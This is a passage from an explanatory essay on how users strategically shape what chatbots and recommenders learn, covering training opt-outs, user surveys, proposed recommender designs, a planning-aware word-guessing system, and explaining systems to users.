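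The settings also have exceptions. Anthropic may train its safeguards on conversations that its safety systems flag, and OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out.

Gemini users can view, correct and delete a summary of what it has saved about them, and can delete an old chat to stop Gemini using it. This lets people speak freely first and decide later what the chatbot should keep, as some people who built emotional-support chatbots wanted. But changing a setting later can't undo training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that once a user opts out, the company leaves their stored chats out of future training runs, although the data remain in finished models and in runs already under way.

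The companies do not appear to publish opt-out rates. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the UK in 2024. Most did not know that their conversations could train models or that they could opt out.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Participants imagined a chatbot with a particular privacy control and rated how it would affect their willingness to confide in it. Controls for deleting conversations or accounts raised willingness most. The training opt-out raised it less, and participants had trouble understanding how it worked. Participants often doubted that the controls would do what the company promised. A private mode can therefore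 fail even when the company keeps its promise, because users who doubt it will keep holding back.

The benefit may also be modest for people who do trust the setting. In a survey by Haupt and colleagues, most TikTok users said a private mode would not change their behavior. Nobody has yet randomly assigned real users to such a mode and measured whether they got more out of the service.

### Who is left to teach

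A person who opts out of training loses almost nothing, because their data would hardly have changed a shared model. But if many people opt out, the model learns only from the remaining users, whose preferences may differ from theirs.

Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer short answers and 400 prefer long ones. Half of the first group opt out of training, but only a tenth of the second do. The company has data from 300 people who like short answers and 360 who like long ones. If it trains the model to please most of the people in its data, everyone gets long answers, including the 340 who opted out.

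Company defaults also make the training data uneven. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but on business customers' data only if they opt in. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its commercial products. Models that people use at work may therefore be trained disproportionately on conversations from personal accounts.

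A developer could give more weight to the kinds of user missing from its data, but it would need to know what those users want, and it has agreed not to use their conversations. It could instead pay a representative group of people to take part in a separate study. Opting out could also improve the data if people who distrust the system would otherwise have given it false details. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing who opts out.

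### A separate channel for lessons

Another remedy is to train the shared model only on what users choose to send, rather than on their ordinary use. Someone who opts out of training but occasionally presses thumbs-up has a rough version of this. However, a ChatGPT user who wants to report that one paragraph was too long may be sending the whole conversation.

Haupt and colleagues argue for explicit signals because people can give them without choosing between content they enjoy now and recommendations they want later. The cat-video user could watch the video, press "show me fewer of these" and get the full 6 points minus the small effort of pressing the button. This works only if the app stops counting the view or lets the button override it. Otherwise, the user still has a reason to skip the video.

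A separate channel for explicit feedback can spare people the sacrifice, but it doesn't make their ratings sincere. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a recommender can use explicit feedback without considering whether users are being strategic, but the evidence from users is against this. One of their own respondents pressed "like" on animal videos they didn't enjoy to escape a dark feed, and participants in the music-player experiment rated far more songs when they heard that ratings counted.

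It also leaves the company with less data, because every listener produces listening times but many rarely rate anything. Those who do may not be typical. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o shows the risk of giving too much weight to a few button presses.

Cen and colleagues recommend feedback tools for a different reason: the tools can reduce the user's need to outwit the system. They call an algorithm "κ-trustworthy" if it gives users no incentive to act strategically and gives them an average benefit of at least κ. Both conditions matter, because algorithms that meet the first can differ in benefit. In the cat-video example, a feed that never learns and the app that lets the user watch without teaching it both meet the first condition. The feed is worth only 0.4 an item in the long run, while the app's later items are worth 0.5 each.

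They also suggest offering several algorithms. A listener who can switch to a feed for discovering new music has less need to imitate someone with adventurous tastes, and the company can learn from the switch what was wrong with the old feed. Cen and colleagues argue for both suggestions but don't test either in a trial. Maintaining several algorithms would cost the company more, and users would have to understand the differences between them.

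### Three changes to a recommender

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes to the recommender itself. Their support is mathematical and comes from the model in which minority users avoid mainstream content for fear of ending up with the majority's feed. That model assumes a recommender designed to give users what they want, so the proofs do not cover a company that profits from giving them something else.

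One proposal is to give the minority more weight than its share of the data, for instance by copying its members' records before training. Suppose 100 new users have records that don't indicate their tastes, and 40 of them belong to the minority. A recommender that has to pick one feed for all of them picks the majority's. Multiplying the minority's share by 1.3 raises it to 52 per cent, so the recommender picks the minority's feed instead. That feed suits 40 people rather than 60, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the change can lower total welfare.

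The proof covers a population with two types of user, one of which distorts what it consumes. It shows that one behaviour would leave the favoured group at least as well off during the learning phase, and that a possibly different behaviour would leave it at least as well off afterwards. It does not show that the group gets both results together, or that its members would choose either behaviour. Copying the records also copies the distortion, so if minority users have been refusing mainstream videos, the enlarged dataset contains even more refusals.

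The next proposal is to promise users that the recommender will ignore content everyone likes, which works as an automatic private mode. If watching a mainstream video can't affect how the recommender classifies someone, minority users can watch it freely. Haupt and colleagues prove that people who had been distorting their use of this content can benefit more during the learning phase. They warn that the recommender then has less evidence, so later recommendations may be worse.

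How much they suffer depends on what the recommender shows people whose remaining record is empty. The table gives each group's average total over both phases, calculated from the paper's main example, again with ε = 0.1.

| What the recommender does | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 2.07 | 1.57 |
| Ignores mainstream viewing, serves majority content when in doubt | 1.08 | 2.63 |
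| Ignores mainstream viewing, serves mainstream content when in doubt | 2.40 | 2.49 |

A promise meant to protect the minority halves what the minority gets if the recommender falls back on majority content, but benefits both groups if it falls back on mainstream content. With the mainstream fallback, the recommender ignores mainstream viewing when it classifies a particular person, but still uses everyone's viewing to learn that both groups like mainstream content. A company that makes such a promise therefore also needs a good fallback.

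Haupt and colleagues also claim that being able to make these promises never introduces outcomes with lower welfare. Their proof assumes that removing a player's options cannot create a new equilibrium, an outcome in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. That is false in general, because the removed option may have been the one the player would have switched to. The result about the learning phase does not depend on this assumption.

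The last proposal is to show new users items that better identify which group they belong to. An item is more informative when the groups differ more in how much they like it. Suppose two groups are equally common, and a video is liked by 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second. A user who likes it has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the first group. For a video liked by 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, the chance is 90 per cent. But half of the users shown that video won't enjoy it. More users would enjoy a video that 90 per cent of both groups like, but their responses wouldn't help identify their group.

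Each goal has its own proof. More informative items improve later recommendations if everyone consumes honestly, and items that every group likes at least as much improve the learning phase if consumption stays the same. Neither proof covers people who change their behaviour because the items have changed. A more revealing item gives a strategic user more reason to respond carefully, so the benefit could be smaller than in the proof.

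### A system that expects its users to teach

Designers can try to build systems that interpret strategic behaviour instead of discouraging it. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), at Aalto University in Finland, describe one in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*. They point out that most recommenders learn a profile of a passive user, who only reacts to each item. Their system models a user who may be planning ahead, based on how they expect the system to adapt.

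*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with a word-guessing task. A person has a target word in mind, and the system asks whether other words are relevant to it. A naive person judges each word by itself. If the target is "violin" and the system asks about "theatre", they probably say no. Someone planning ahead might say yes, expecting the next question to be closer to music.

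The researchers represent the planner's choice with a formula:

chance of yes = e^(βY) ÷ (e^(βY) + e^(βN))

Y is how relevant the next word is likely to be if the person says yes, N is the same for no, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better answer. At β = 0, they answer at random. At β = 20, the value in the main simulations, they have an 88 per cent chance of saying yes when Y exceeds N by 0.1. The system infers from the answer which target words would have led a planner to give it.

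The system models a user who in turn models a simpler system that takes answers literally. This lets the system learn more from each answer. If there are only two candidate words, a user who plans perfectly says yes to the better one and no to the other, so one answer identifies the target. A system that treats answers as noisy ratings has to ask about both words several times.

People don't always plan, so Peltola and colleagues also built a version that allows for both possibilities and estimates from the answers how much the person is planning. They compared the versions in 100 simulated tasks, each with 30 questions and 100 words drawn from a set of 10,000. Simulated users who planned one step ahead got better results than naive users, even when the system interpreted their answers literally, and better still when it assumed they were planning. But naive users did much worse with a system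 that assumed planning, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching. For both kinds of user, the mixed version did about as well as the version with the correct assumption.

Ten university students and researchers then tried the literal and mixed versions without being told which was which. Each person helped both versions find 20 target words, with 15 questions per word. The mixed version found relevant words more efficiently, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

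That is encouraging for such a small study, but the participants' only job was to teach. They lost nothing by saying yes to "theatre", whereas a listener who skips a song misses hearing it. So the study shows that a system can learn more by allowing for people's planning, but not that people then give up less. The participants also all had a clear goal and had agreed to help. Cen and colleagues doubt that a platform can correct ordinary data in this way, because people act strategically for many different reasons.

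The method is also hard to scale. With 100 possible items, an exact calculation three steps ahead has to cover a million sequences for each possible answer. Peltola and colleagues used an approximation and found that planning three or four steps ahead improved the simulated results further. In other simulations, very unreliable teachers made the system perform worse.

### Telling people how the system learns

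All of these remedies work better if people know about them. Microsoft's design guidance recommends that an AI system immediately show or explain how a user's actions will affect its later behaviour, and that it let people give feedback during normal use. A music app could do both by displaying "We'll play less of this artist" after a skip, with a button to cancel. A listener who only wanted a different song could then cancel the change before it affected their feed.

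The objection is that explanations change the data. In the music-player experiment, changing only the description of the algorithm changed how many songs people rated. A company that announces that likes will count for more will get more of them, and could mistakenly conclude that people prefer the new recommendations.

A company that doesn't explain its system still gets distorted data, however, because people bring theories from other services. It then has to guess what its users believe, whereas a company that explains the system at least knows what it told them. Peltola and colleagues make the related point that a system that models its users' planning depends on those users being able to predict what it will do.

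An explanation may also affect whether people contribute data at all. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes students deciding whether a chatbot could train on their conversations. Four opted out and five did not. One of the five had intended to opt out but changed their mind after reading a description of the setting that matched ChatGPT's. One of the four who opted out wasn't confident that doing so would protect anything private.

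Services may help users most by explaining which actions do not train the system. If a music service learns only from ratings and says so, listeners can play what they like, and any strategic behaviour shifts to the ratings, where it interferes little with their enjoyment. The music-player experiment offers only weak evidence that people then stop managing their listening times. The explanation also has to be true, because a company that secretly kept using listening time would give its users good reason to distrust the next one.

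For a personal learner, the gain in control seems to justify the change in the data, because someone who misuses the explanation mostly spoils their own feed. Explaining a shared model calls for more caution, because a precise account of what it rewards would help honest users teach it but would also help an organised group mislead it, harming everyone else who uses it. The developer could still tell people whether their conversations train the model and how to refuse, since neither fact would help an attacker much.
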